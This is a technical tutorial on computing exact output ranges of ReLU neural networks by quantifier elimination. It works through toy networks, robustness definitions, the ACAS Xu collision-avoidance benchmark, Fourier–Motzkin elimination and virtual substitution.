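# Computing exact output ranges of neural networks by quantifier elimination

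## Output ranges and robustness of ReLU networks

A neural network is a function that turns input numbers into output numbers through many multiplications and additions. Neural network verification tries to prove statements about this function for every input in some set, usually because the network controls something where a mistake would be serious. One basic property of a network is its output range, the set of values an output can take when the inputs stay within certain limits. Most verification tools either return limits that are safe but too wide, or answer yes or no to one particular limit. Quantifier elimination, a procedure from mathematical logic that rewrites a formula containing "there exists" or "for all" as an equivalent formula without them, can produce the range itself. Ren, Chandrasekar and Murugesan (2019), in *Using Quantifier Elimination to Enhance the Safety Assurance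 of Deep Neural Networks*, tried this at Honeywell Aerospace on a small network for aircraft collision avoidance.

### Neurons and their states

A feed-forward network arranges its neurons in layers, and values travel in one direction, from the inputs through the hidden layers to the outputs. A hidden neuron works in two steps. It first computes a weighted sum of the values a₁, …, aₙ from the layer before,

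z = w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ + b,

where the weights w and the bias b are constants left over from training. It then applies an activation function to z. In a ReLU network (the name stands for rectified linear unit) that function is

a = max(0, z),

so a positive sum passes through unchanged and a negative one becomes 0. Ren and colleagues treat the two steps as separate nodes and speak of a neuron's z-range and its a-range. Since max(0, z) never decreases as z grows, a z-range from l to u gives an a-range from max(0, l) to max(0, u). All the difficulty lies in finding the z-range.

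A box of inputs sets a lower and an upper limit for each input separately. Over that box, a hidden neuron is in one of three states. It is always active if z never drops below 0; then a = z, and the neuron is linear. It is always inactive if z never rises above 0; then a = 0, and later layers can ignore it. If z takes both signs, the neuron is branching, and it behaves as one linear function on part of the box and another on the rest. The state depends on both the neuron and the box, and many branching neurons become always active or always inactive when the box shrinks. This strongly affects which problems an exact method can solve in practice.

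A toy network shows all three. Let the single input x run from −1 to 2, and let three hidden neurons compute

z₁ = x + 2, z₂ = x − 3, z₃ = x.

The sum z₁ runs from 1 to 4, so its neuron is always active. The sum z₂ runs from −4 to −1, so its neuron is always inactive. The third neuron switches between inactive and active at x = 0. If the output is y = a₁ + a₂ − 2a₃, then y equals x + 2 for negative x and 2 − x for positive x. It rises from 1 to its maximum of 2 at x = 0 and falls to 0 at x = 2.

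### Exact ranges and over-approximations

For a network f and an input region η, *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) defines the output reachable set as

Reach(f, η) = {f(x) : x ∈ η}.

If the network has several outputs, this is the joint output set, which contains every output vector the network produces over η and so preserves the relations between the outputs. The exact range of a single output is the set of values it takes over η. In the toy network, the exact range of y is [0, 2].

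The exact range of one output over a box is an interval, so two numbers are enough to describe it. Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, use the fact that ReLU networks are Lipschitz continuous, which means that an output can change at most some constant times as fast as the input. The output therefore takes every value between its lowest and its highest.

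The joint output set is rarely so simple, and the separate ranges do not determine it. If the toy network has a second output, y′ = 3 − a₃, the exact range of y′ is [1, 3]. This overlaps the range of y, but y is smaller than y′ by at least 1 at every input. The pair y = 2, y′ = 1 fits both ranges but never occurs, because y reaches 2 only at x = 0, where y′ is 3. One therefore cannot tell from the two ranges alone that y is always smaller. The Honeywell prototype has the same limitation, because it compares the ranges of different outputs and returns "UNKNOWN" when they overlap.

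An over-approximation is a set that contains every reachable value and possibly some unreachable ones. The crudest way to get one is to treat neurons as independent. In the toy network, a₁ lies in [1, 4] and a₃ in [0, 2], so y lies between 1 − 4 = −3 and 4 − 0 = 4. This range is correct but far too wide, because a₁ and a₃ depend on the same x. For example, when a₁ is 4, a₃ is 2. Bound propagation, which passes simple limits forward from layer to layer, also produces over-approximations, though usually less crudely.

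A verifier checks a property consisting of what Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, calls a precondition, which specifies the inputs to consider, and a postcondition, which the outputs for those inputs must satisfy. A counterexample is an input that meets the precondition but whose output violates the postcondition. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gives the usual definitions of soundness and completeness. A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier returns "holds", and complete if it never returns "unknown" and every "violated" is a real violation. In practice, completeness means that the verifier will reach an answer given enough time. An over-approximation of the output range is enough for soundness. For example, the enclosure [−3, 4] is enough to prove that y ≤ 5. It is not enough to prove that y ≤ 3, although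 that is also true, so a complete verifier would have to keep working until it could decide.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means roughly that no known complete method stays fast on every large instance. The obvious approach is to try every combination of active and inactive neurons, which for n neurons means up to 2ⁿ linear problems. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on networks that come with robustness guarantees, gives this as the reason current verification work concentrates on incomplete methods. That seems too sweeping, since Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list seven tools, and the teams behind at least two, PyRAT and nnenum, claim completeness for ReLU networks.

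### Why testing cannot establish a range

At five evenly spaced inputs, −1, −0.25, 0.5, 1.25 and 2, the toy network outputs 1, 1.75, 1.5, 0.75 and 0. The largest of these, 1.75, is below the true maximum of 2. A finer grid gets closer, but it reaches the maximum only if it contains x = 0. Establishing an output range requires showing which values the network can produce and which it cannot. Each test shows that one value is reachable, but no number of tests can show that a value is unreachable.

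Tests can support such a claim if more is known about the function. The toy output never changes faster than its input, and no input lies more than 0.375 from a tested one, so y cannot exceed 1.75 + 0.375 = 2.125. This bound is proven, but it is an over-approximation. Testing would give the exact range if the test points included the corners of the function's linear pieces, where its extremes occur. Here the corners are −1, 0 and 2. In a real network, finding them requires working out which combinations of active and inactive neurons occur, which is the original problem.

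Random tests can also be misleading. In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) trained small classifiers on pictures of clothing and of traffic signs and checked whether their outputs were robust to slight changes in a picture. When they drew the changes at random, between 98% and 100% of the samples passed. When they ran the verifier Marabou on an ordinarily trained clothing network, it confirmed that the outputs stayed close for only 0.5% of 200 test images. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the verified networks had 30 hidden neurons and the sampled ones had 100. Still, the sampling result provides almost no evidence that bad inputs are absent, because in more than a handful of dimensions a random point is unlikely to land in a small bad region. Casadio and colleagues leave this result out of their detailed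 discussion.

The competition report by Kaulen and colleagues describes one entrant, SobolBox, which spreads sample points over the input box, improves the most extreme ones by local optimisation and checks the results against the property. If it finds no violation, it returns "unsat", which normally means that no counterexample exists. Its developer describes this verdict as "high-confidence but unsound".

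### Two definitions of robustness

Much of the interest in ranges comes from robustness, the requirement that a small change to the input should not change the output much. Both definitions below consider every input x within distance δ of a reference input x₀. If distance means the largest change in any single input coordinate, as in the aircraft experiments of Katz and colleagues, this neighbourhood is a box. The i-th output is fᵢ(x), and the label L(x) is the output with the best score.

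A network is δ-locally robust at x₀ if

∀x: ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ ⇒ L(x) = L(x₀).

It is (δ, ε)-locally robust at x₀ if

∀x: ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ ⇒ |fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x₀)| ≤ ε for every output i.

The second version comes from *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which uses strict inequalities. Ren and colleagues use the form above.

The label definition ignores how far the scores move. Casadio and colleagues imagine a network that classifies an image as a 7 with 51% confidence, and a faint disturbance that raises the confidence to 91%. The definition is satisfied because the label is still 7, though such a large change is clearly a fault. The definition also needs a separate δ for each reference input, because a point deep inside a region with one label should keep its label under larger disturbances than a point near the edge. In *Reluplex*,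 Katz and colleagues tested five points on one collision-avoidance network. Three were robust at δ = 0.1, the largest value they tried, while another stopped being robust between 0.025 and 0.05. Requiring robustness with the same δ at every point of a box would force the network to give every input the same label, because any two points are joined by a chain of steps no longer than δ and the label could not change at any step.

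The output-change definition does not depend on the label. If the confidence in the 7 falls from 51% to 49%, the label changes even though the scores barely move. So neither definition implies the other in general. However, if the highest score at x₀ exceeds every other score by more than 2ε, (δ, ε)-robustness also guarantees the label, because each score can change by at most ε. Katz and colleagues preferred the output-change definition because it makes sense even near a boundary between labels, but they left open how to choose the reference points, δ, and ε.

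A network can satisfy either definition at x₀ even if its answer there is wrong. Both definitions also cover only the neighbourhoods chosen for checking. Katz and colleagues also defined a global version, which compares every pair of nearby inputs in a region, but checking it required encoding two copies of the network side by side. In 2017 their tool could check the local properties on networks with several hundred neurons and the global one on networks with a few dozen. The local form is still used. For example, *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) checks a property effectively equivalent to the output-change definition around each training point of a drone controller.

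### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft of ACAS X, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems that the US Federal Aviation Administration and NASA were developing when Ren and colleagues wrote. It uses sensor data about the drone and a nearby intruder to advise a horizontal turn. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which is awkwardly large for certified avionics hardware. A set of neural networks trained to replace the table needs less than 3 MB. Earlier certification practice included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that these cannot rule out faults in a network whose inputs vary continuously.

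Seven quantities describe an encounter. Two of them select the network: the previous advisory, with 5 possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, cut into 9 steps. Hence 5 × 9 = 45 networks. Each takes the other five quantities as inputs:

- the distance to the intruder,
- the angle at which the intruder lies,
- the intruder's heading relative to the drone's,
- the drone's speed,
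- the intruder's speed.

Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons, 300 in all, and five output neurons that compute a weighted sum with no activation function. The outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3.0. The chosen advisory is the one with the lowest score, whereas most classifiers choose the highest.

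The ACAS Xu networks are tiny by current standards, with about 13,000 parameters each. VNN-COMP 2025 also included an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Participants still voted ACAS Xu into the regular track that year, and its long use makes it a convenient benchmark for a new method. One of its standard properties, which Albarghouthi writes out in full, limits the range of an output: if the intruder is slow and at least 55,947 feet away, and the drone is fast, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below 1500.

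### What an exact range settles

Suppose a tool reports that this score is at most 1700. If that bound is an over-approximation, an engineer cannot tell whether the score ever exceeds 1500. The excess may be an artefact of the method, like the bound of 4 in the toy network, where y never exceeds 2. If 1700 is the top of the exact range, some permitted input produces exactly that score, so the property is false and the engineer still has to find the input. The property itself may be wrong, however, so violating it does not always mean that the network behaves badly. In 35 of 36 networks, *Reluplex* found inputs that made "clear of conflict" the worst-scoring advisory for a distant, slow intruder. Katz and colleagues report that this later turned out to be acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away.

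## Writing the output range as a logical formula

Quantifier elimination takes a formula as input, so the first step in computing a range is to write the network, the box of allowed inputs and the question about the output as a single formula. For a ReLU network, linear equations and inequalities joined by "and" (∧) and "or" (∨) are enough.

### Encoding the network

The encoding has one variable for each input x, each weighted sum z, each activation a, and the output y. Three kinds of constraint connect these variables.

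- An input that may vary from l to u contributes l ≤ x ∧ x ≤ u.
- A weighted sum contributes a linear equation, z = w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ + b. The output contributes one too, with y in place of z.
- A ReLU contributes a choice between two cases, (z < 0 ∧ a = 0) ∨ (z ≥ 0 ∧ a = z).

Joining all of these with ∧ gives the complete encoding. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) used it for image classifiers, and Ren and colleagues cite that version. The encoding also covers convolutional layers, which compute weighted sums, and max-pooling layers, which output the largest of several values and so need a choice between cases, as a ReLU does.

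Albarghouthi writes a ReLU as two implications instead, (z > 0 ⇒ a = z) ∧ (z ≤ 0 ⇒ a = 0). This is equivalent to the form with ∨, because every value of z meets exactly one of the two conditions, and z = 0 gives a = 0 in either version. The form with ∨ makes it easier to see that the difficulty comes from the disjunctions. Albarghouthi notes that without them, a solver could handle the problem in polynomial time.

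The formula's length grows in proportion to the number of neurons and connections. For one output of an ACAS Xu network, it consists of 10 inequalities for the five inputs, 301 linear equations and 300 two-case disjunctions. It has 605 variables besides y: 5 inputs, 300 weighted sums and 300 activations. A program can easily write this formula, but the range is hard to compute because the disjunctions give 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, even though most of them are impossible, either on their own or within the input box.

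Bastani and colleagues wanted the distance from an image to the nearest adversarial example, a slightly altered input that the network labels differently. They considered the exact problem intractable, so instead of solving the full encoding, they searched only the region around each image in which no neuron changes state. A closer adversarial example may lie just outside that region, so their estimate of the distance can be too large. For the same reason, computing an exact output range requires taking every region into account.

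### The range formula and its proof

Let Box(x) stand for the input constraints and Net(x, z, a, y) for all the others, where x, z and a now stand for whole lists of variables. The range formula is

R(y) = ∃x ∃z ∃a (Box(x) ∧ Net(x, z, a, y)).

The quantifier ∃ means "there exist real numbers such that". It applies to every variable except y, so y is the only free variable and the formula's truth depends only on its value. For example, ∃x (y ≥ x²) is true exactly when y ≥ 0, and quantifier elimination would return that condition. Applied to R(y), quantifier elimination returns a condition on y without the inputs or the hidden neurons.

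For any number c, R(c) is true exactly when some input in the box makes the network output c. The proof has two directions.

If the network outputs c for some input in the box, then R(c) is true. Running the network on that input gives a value for every weighted sum and activation. These values satisfy all the linear equations, because the network uses those equations to compute them, and each ReLU satisfies one of its two cases. So the values that R(c) requires exist.

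Now suppose that R(c) is true. Then there are values of x, z and a that satisfy all the constraints, with x in the box. The equations for the first hidden layer force each z to equal the weighted sum that the network computes for this x. If z is negative, only the first case of the ReLU can hold, so a = 0. Otherwise, only the second can hold, so a = z. In both cases a = max(0, z), as in the network. The second layer therefore has the correct inputs, and the same argument applies to it and to each later layer in turn. The output equation then forces c to be the network's output for x.

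The first direction guarantees that the formula includes every reachable value, and the second guarantees that it includes no others. Both apply to the network evaluated in exact real arithmetic. A computer rounds numbers when it runs the network, so its outputs may differ slightly.

An ordinary verification query uses the same encoding differently. It asks whether

(Box(x) ∧ Net(x, z, a, y)) ⇒ Property(x, y)

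holds for all values of all the variables. No variable is free, so the answer can only be yes or no. Ren and colleagues point out that checking whether a formula has a solution is itself a case of quantifier elimination, in which every variable has a quantifier and only "true" or "false" can remain. Leaving y free gives an answer that is useful for more than one question. Once the range is known, an engineer can check y ≤ 1500 or any other condition on y alone without going back to the network.

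The hidden variables are not strictly necessary, since the inputs determine their values. Grohe, Steegmans and Van den Bussche (2024), in *Query languages for neural networks*, consider formulas that treat the network as a single function from inputs to outputs. One could use such a formula to find, for example, the smallest change to a rejected credit application that would get it approved. They show that quantifier elimination can answer these queries, in principle in polynomial time. This result is much less helpful for computing ranges, because it treats ReLU as a built-in operation that needs no disjunction. A formula that uses only ordinary linear conditions on x and y may need a separate case for each linear piece of the network, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially with depth. Hidden variables keep the formula short, but each one adds a quantifier, and Grohe and colleagues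 note that the exponential growth in computation comes mainly from the number of variables and quantifiers. They also describe the algorithms as "notoriously complex" and present their language mainly as a benchmark for what other query languages can express.

### A small example network

The following network is small enough to solve by hand, but both of its hidden neurons are branching. It has one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output:

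h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(x + 1/2), y = h₁ − h₂.

The letter h stands for a hidden neuron's activation. In this case, the weighted sums are simply x and x + 1/2, so one can substitute them directly and do without separate z variables. The full range formula is

∃x ∃h₁ ∃h₂ (
−1 ≤ x ∧ x ≤ 1
∧ ((x < 0 ∧ h₁ = 0) ∨ (x ≥ 0 ∧ h₁ = x))
∧ ((x + 1/2 < 0 ∧ h₂ = 0) ∨ (x + 1/2 ≥ 0 ∧ h₂ = x + 1/2))
∧ y = h₁ − h₂ ).

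The input x = −1/4 shows that −1/4 is in the range. The first neuron is inactive, so h₁ = 0, and the second is active, so h₂ = 1/4. These values of x, h₁ and h₂ satisfy every line of the formula with y = −1/4.

With only one input, a sketch of the graph is enough to find the range. As x rises from −1, the output stays at 0 until x = −1/2, then falls to −1/2 at x = 0. After that it stays at −1/2 because h₁ and h₂ rise at the same rate. The range is therefore [−1/2, 0], and an elimination procedure has to find this interval from the formula alone.

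The example also shows why each ReLU needs both of its cases in full. If we replaced the condition on h₁ with the simpler h₁ ≥ 0 ∧ h₁ ≥ x, which needs no disjunction, the formula would still include every reachable output, because the true value of h₁ always satisfies the new condition. But x = −1, h₁ = 1/4 and h₂ = 0 would also satisfy the formula, giving y = 1/4, which the network never outputs. The second direction of the proof would then fail, and the formula would describe an over-approximation of the output range.

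### The form of the answer

After elimination, the formula contains only comparisons of y with constants, joined by "and" and "or". For one output over a box, it always describes a single interval [min, max], although such formulas can in general describe several separate intervals and isolated points. The range has no gaps because the box is connected, and it includes both endpoints because the box is closed and bounded.

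These conditions matter when the input region is not a box. Two separate boxes can produce a range with a gap, even for the network y = x, and strict limits such as 0 < x < 1 can leave the endpoints out of the range. Even for a box, a solver may return the interval in overlapping pieces. For the example network, it could return y = 0 ∨ (−1/2 ≤ y ∧ y ≤ 0) ∨ y = −1/2, with one piece for each combination of active and inactive neurons that occurs. Only three of the four combinations occur, because having h₁ active and h₂ inactive would require both x ≥ 0 and x < −1/2.

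If several outputs are free, the answer describes the joint output set. Choosing one case for every ReLU restricts the inputs to a polytope, a bounded region with flat sides, because each choice adds a linear inequality to those of the box. Within this polytope, every neuron and every output is a linear function of the input plus a constant, as *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) sets out for networks of any depth. Such a function maps a polytope to another polytope, possibly of lower dimension, such as a line segment or a point. There are finitely many choices, so the joint output set is a finite union of polytopes. Katz and colleagues call this division into linear problems case-splitting.

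This union need not be convex, meaning that a straight line between two of its points may leave it. For example, if we treat h₁ and h₂ in the example network as two outputs, then as x rises from −1 to 1, the pair (h₁, h₂) traces two line segments, from (0, 0) to (0, 1/2) and from there to (1, 3/2). These segments make up the joint output set. The point (1/2, 3/4) is halfway between (0, 0) and (1, 3/2) but is not in the set, because h₁ = 1/2 requires x = 1/2, which makes h₂ equal to 1.

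### Where the formula came from

The range formula comes from work by Hao Ren, Matthew Clark and Ratnesh Kumar on ordinary engineered systems. They wanted to derive a system's guarantees from those of its components. They describe each component by a contract A ⇒ G, where A is an assumption about the component and G is what it guarantees if A holds. The connections between components add equations, such as "the output of the first equals the input of the second". A system property is any statement about the system's external inputs and outputs that follows from the contracts and connections, and the strongest such property implies all the others.

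Ren, Kumar and Clark give the formula for this strongest property in *ReLIC*, a 2019 conference paper, and trace the idea to their papers of 2016 and 2018. Ren had also presented it in a 2017 talk, with an earlier prototype called RELIQE. The formula joins all the contracts and connections with ∧ and puts ∃ in front of every internal variable. In a longer 2021 paper with the same short title, Ren, Kumar and Clark prove that it is the strongest system property. It is a system property because it follows from the contracts and connections and mentions only external variables. It is the strongest because, if some external values satisfy it, there are internal values that together with them satisfy all the contracts and connections, so every other system property must hold for those external values too.

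One of their examples has three components. For inputs below 20, component A guarantees an output less than twice its input, and B guarantees an output less than its input plus 15. A takes the system's input s, B takes A's output, and C adds the outputs of A and B. For s up to 10, quantifier elimination shows that the system's output is below 4s + 15. The property to check is that the output stays below 50 whenever s is below 10. This does not follow for real numbers, since all three contracts allow an output of 50 when s = 9. For whole numbers, the output is at most 4s + 12, which is at most 48 when s is below 10, so the property holds.

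The strongest property is therefore only as precise as the contracts. An output of 50 is compatible with the three contracts, but the actual components might never produce it. Neural networks avoid this problem because a neuron's contract is the exact equation it computes. If the layers are the components and their connections are the links, the strongest property describes exactly what the network does. Ren and colleagues used this argument in the 2019 Honeywell paper to prove that their formula gives the precise range. Their formula also puts ∃ in front of the network's inputs, which the contract framework would leave free, because a range concerns only the output. A feed-forward network has no memory, so it does not need the part of the ReLIC work on properties over several time steps.

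The 2021 paper applies the same method to models in Simulink, a program in which engineers build systems out of connected blocks. One model computes the absolute value of an input between −5 and 5. It multiplies the input by −1, then uses a switch to output the original value if the input is at least 0 and the negated value otherwise. An analysis that treats the two values as independent gives an output range of [−5, 5], whereas quantifier elimination gives [0, 5].

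According to Ren and colleagues, Honeywell adopted this method in HiLiTE, its tool suite for verifying avionics software, where range analysis helps find defects such as a possible division by zero. Ren works at Honeywell, so this is a developer's account of a tool used by his employer. For neural networks, Ren and colleagues give the range formula and refer to the 2019 experiments. They describe these experiments as propagating precise ranges for the ACAS Xu networks, although the experiments covered only one of the 45 networks.

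## Eliminating the quantifiers

The range formula R(y) is correct, but it does not show directly which values the range contains. To check whether a network can output 3, one would have to substitute 3 for y and search for an input and hidden values that satisfy every constraint. Quantifier elimination does this for all values of y at once by keeping y as a symbol while removing the other variables.

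### Theories that admit quantifier elimination

In logic, a theory fixes a domain of objects and a vocabulary for writing formulas about them. The encoding of a ReLU network belongs to linear real arithmetic, whose formulas compare sums of real variables with constant coefficients. Nonlinear real arithmetic also allows products of variables. *Quantifier Elimination Meets Treewidth* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a theory as admitting quantifier elimination if some algorithm turns every formula with quantifiers into an equivalent formula of the same theory without them. In school algebra, for example, if a is not 0, then ∃x (ax² + bx + c = 0) is equivalent to b² − 4ac ≥ 0, which contains only the coefficients.

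Whether quantifiers can be eliminated depends on which symbols the language has. Over the real numbers, ∃x (y = x²) means y ≥ 0, which a language with equations but no order cannot express without quantifiers. Over the integers, ∃x (y = 2x) means that y is even, which no combination of linear comparisons can express. *A Survey of Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2016) gives this example and notes that the integers therefore need an extra symbol for divisibility by a constant. Over the reals, the same formula is true for every y and needs no extra symbol.

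Around 1930, the logician Alfred Tarski proved that real arithmetic with both addition and multiplication admits quantifier elimination. It follows that an algorithm can decide every formula without free variables, and that every range formula has a quantifier-free equivalent, even for a network built from polynomials. The theorem does not limit how long the elimination takes. Wu and colleagues note that Tarski's own procedure is not elementary recursive, which means that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds its running time.

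ReLU networks need only the linear part of this theory, which has much simpler procedures. A procedure can start with the innermost quantifier and work outwards, so that each step removes one quantifier from a formula that contains no others. It can treat "for all x, φ" as "there is no x for which φ fails", so it only has to remove "there exists". Since ∃x (φ ∨ ψ) is equivalent to (∃x φ) ∨ (∃x ψ), it can also handle each alternative separately. This reduces the problem to removing a single variable from a list of linear constraints joined by "and".

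### Fourier–Motzkin elimination

Consider a network with no hidden neurons, y = x₁ − x₂, and let both inputs vary from 0 to 1. Its range formula is

∃x₁ ∃x₂ (0 ≤ x₁ ∧ x₁ ≤ 1 ∧ 0 ≤ x₂ ∧ x₂ ≤ 1 ∧ y = x₁ − x₂).

The equation takes care of x₁. It gives x₁ = y + x₂, and substituting this into the other constraints leaves

∃x₂ (0 ≤ y + x₂ ∧ y + x₂ ≤ 1 ∧ 0 ≤ x₂ ∧ x₂ ≤ 1).

Now there is no equation left to use. Solving each inequality for x₂ gives two lower bounds, 0 and −y, and two upper bounds, 1 and 1 − y. A suitable x₂ exists exactly when no lower bound is greater than any upper bound. There are four pairs to write down:

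- 0 ≤ 1, which is always true;
- 0 ≤ 1 − y, which means y ≤ 1;
- −y ≤ 1, which means y ≥ −1;
- −y ≤ 1 − y, which is always true.

The result is −1 ≤ y ≤ 1, the exact range.

Joseph Fourier proposed this method in 1827 and Theodore Motzkin rediscovered it in 1936. It works because, if every lower bound is at most every upper bound, the largest lower bound is a value of x₂ that satisfies all the inequalities. The method pairs every lower bound with every upper bound because the bounds usually contain other variables, so which lower bound is largest depends on values that are still unknown. *FMplex* (Promies, Nalbach and colleagues, 2023) gives two further rules that complete the method. If either bound in a pair is strict, the new inequality is strict too. If a variable has only lower bounds or only upper bounds, the method drops all its inequalities, because a large enough or small enough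 value always satisfies them.

The four inequalities in x₂ and y describe a parallelogram with corners (x₂, y) = (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, −1). Eliminating x₂ projects this parallelogram onto the y-axis, which gives the interval from −1 to 1. In higher dimensions the parallelogram becomes a polyhedron, and each elimination projects it onto a space with one fewer dimension.

The intermediate steps are worth keeping because they can be used to find an input that produces a given output. For y = 1, the lower bounds on x₂ are 0 and −1 and the upper bounds are 1 and 0, so x₂ must be 0. The equation then gives x₁ = 1.

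### Virtual substitution

Another way to remove x₂ is to try each lower bound in turn as the largest one. If any x₂ satisfies the four inequalities, the smallest one that does equals one of the lower bounds, so it is enough to test x₂ = 0 and x₂ = −y.

Putting 0 in place of x₂ turns the inequalities into 0 ≤ y ∧ y ≤ 1, and two comparisons that are always true. Putting −y in place of x₂ leaves −1 ≤ y ∧ y ≤ 0. Joining the results with "or" gives

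(0 ≤ y ∧ y ≤ 1) ∨ (−1 ≤ y ∧ y ≤ 0),

so y lies in [0, 1] or in [−1, 0], which together make up the same range as before. Testing the two upper bounds would have worked equally well.

This is virtual substitution. According to *Identifying the Parametric Occurrence of Multiple Steady States for some Biological Networks* (2019), it goes back to an article by Volker Weispfenning in 1988 on formulas in which the quantified variables occur only linearly. Rüdiger Loos and Weispfenning developed the linear version further in 1993, and Weispfenning and his students extended the method to higher degrees. In general, it replaces ∃x φ with a finite disjunction,

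φ[t₁//x] ∨ φ[t₂//x] ∨ … ∨ φ[tₘ//x],

where t₁, …, tₘ are the test terms and φ[t//x] is the formula φ after putting t in place of x.

The double slash marks the substitution as "virtual", because some test terms are not ordinary numbers. If the lower bound r is strict, as in x > r, then r itself fails, so one tests r + ε, a value just above r. If x may have no lower bound, one also has to test −∞, a value smaller than anything in the formula. *A Generalized Framework for Virtual Substitution* (2015) explains how to keep these symbols out of the answer by rewriting each whole comparison instead of inserting a term into it. For example, substituting r + ε into x ≤ u gives r < u, because a value just above r can satisfy x ≤ u only if u is greater than r. Substituting −∞ into x ≤ u gives "true", and into x ≥ l gives "false".

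Virtual substitution can handle formulas that contain "or", whereas Fourier–Motzkin elimination requires a list of constraints joined by "and". When the other variables are fixed, the values of x that satisfy φ form finitely many intervals, and each interval either has no left end or begins at a value taken from one of the comparisons in φ. The lower bounds and equations in the entire formula therefore give enough test terms. This is convenient for ReLU networks, where every branching neuron introduces an "or".

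The main difference between the two methods is that Fourier–Motzkin elimination keeps a single list of inequalities, which may become much longer, while virtual substitution produces multiple cases, each about as short as the original. Promies and colleagues show that the methods are closely related. Their own method, FMplex, starts from Fourier–Motzkin elimination and splits the problem into cases according to which lower bound is the largest. For linear constraints joined by "and", each case is equivalent to substituting one test term.

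### The exact solution of the example network

The example network from the encoding has h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(x + 1/2), y = h₁ − h₂ and x between −1 and 1. Its two branching neurons give four activation cases. Each case fixes which neurons are active, which turns both ReLUs into equations, so substitution removes h₁ and h₂ and leaves only x to eliminate. The encoding uses a strict inequality for an inactive neuron, but the active and inactive cases may both include z = 0 because the ReLU outputs 0 there either way.

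| Active neurons | Conditions on x | Output | Values of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ and h₂ | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | x − (x + 1/2) | −1/2 |
| h₂ only | −1/2 ≤ x ≤ 0 | −(x + 1/2) | [−1/2, 0] |
| neither | −1 ≤ x ≤ −1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| h₁ only | x ≥ 0 and x ≤ −1/2 | x | none |

With both neurons active, x cancels and the output equation becomes y = −1/2. Eliminating x from 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 leaves 0 ≤ 1, which is true, so this case occurs. With only h₂ active, the output equation gives x = −y − 1/2, and substituting this into −1/2 ≤ x ≤ 0 gives −1/2 ≤ y ≤ 0. With neither active, y = 0 and the condition on x again reduces to a true comparison. With only h₁ active, the lower bound 0 and the upper bound −1/2 give 0 ≤ −1/2, which is false, so elimination automatically removes this impossible case. The union of the other three results is [−1/2, 0], as the graph suggested.

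If we had kept the strict inequality, the case with only h₂ active would have given −1/2 < y ≤ 0. The union would have been the same, because the case with both neurons active includes y = −1/2.

Virtual substitution can also treat all four cases as one formula. The test terms for x are then −1, −1/2 and 0, which occur as lower bounds, together with −y − 1/2 and y, which come from the output equations. In this order, the five substitutions give

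y = 0 ∨ y = 0 ∨ y = −1/2 ∨ (−1/2 ≤ y ∧ y ≤ 0) ∨ y = −1/4.

This describes [−1/2, 0] correctly but clumsily. The isolated value −1/4 appears because the solver takes the term y from the impossible case and also tests it in the other three. A solver has to simplify such output after every step, or the redundant parts multiply when it eliminates the next variable.

### How the cost grows

A network with k branching neurons has at most 2ᵏ activation cases, which is 1,024 for ten neurons and more than a million for twenty. The limit can be much lower if the network has few inputs. With five inputs, for example, the weighted sum of a neuron in the first hidden layer is 0 along a flat surface, and twenty such surfaces divide the input space into at most 21,700 pieces. A solver benefits from the lower limit only if it discards impossible cases early.

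Each case needs its own elimination. For one ACAS Xu output, there are 605 variables to eliminate. In a fixed case, all of them except the five inputs have an equation, so substitution removes those 600 without creating new inequalities. The output equation usually removes one of the inputs as well, which leaves four. If eight neurons are branching, the case has 10 inequalities for the box and 8 for the signs of the branching neurons. The other neurons keep the same sign throughout the box and add no inequalities. The table shows how these 18 inequalities could multiply if, at each step, every inequality bounded the variable being removed and the bounds were split as evenly as possible between lower and upper ones.

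| Inputs removed | Fourier–Motzkin: inequalities | Virtual substitution: cases × inequalities in each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 1 × 18 = 18 |
| 1 | 81 | 9 × 17 = 153 |
| 2 | 1,640 | 72 × 16 = 1,152 |
| 3 | 672,400 | 576 × 15 = 8,640 |
| 4 | about 113 billion | 4,032 × 14 = 56,448 |

Fourier–Motzkin elimination is ahead after one variable but far behind after four. If half of n inequalities are lower bounds and half are upper bounds, one step produces (n/2)² = n²/4 inequalities. The next step squares that number again. Jing, Moreno Maza and Talaashrafi (2019), in *Complexity Estimates for Fourier-Motzkin Elimination*, put the number after p steps at the order of (n/2) to the power 2ᵖ. This growth is doubly exponential, because the exponent itself grows exponentially. Promies and colleagues prove a singly exponential bound for FMplex, in which eliminating p variables from n inequalities creates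 at most about p · nᵖ⁺¹ new ones.

Single exponential growth can still make elimination impractical, and Promies and colleagues construct a family of problems on which it occurs. Each problem has n variables to eliminate and only 2n + 1 inequalities, with two lower bounds on each variable. Always branching on the lower bounds leads to 2ⁿ final cases, only one of which has a solution.

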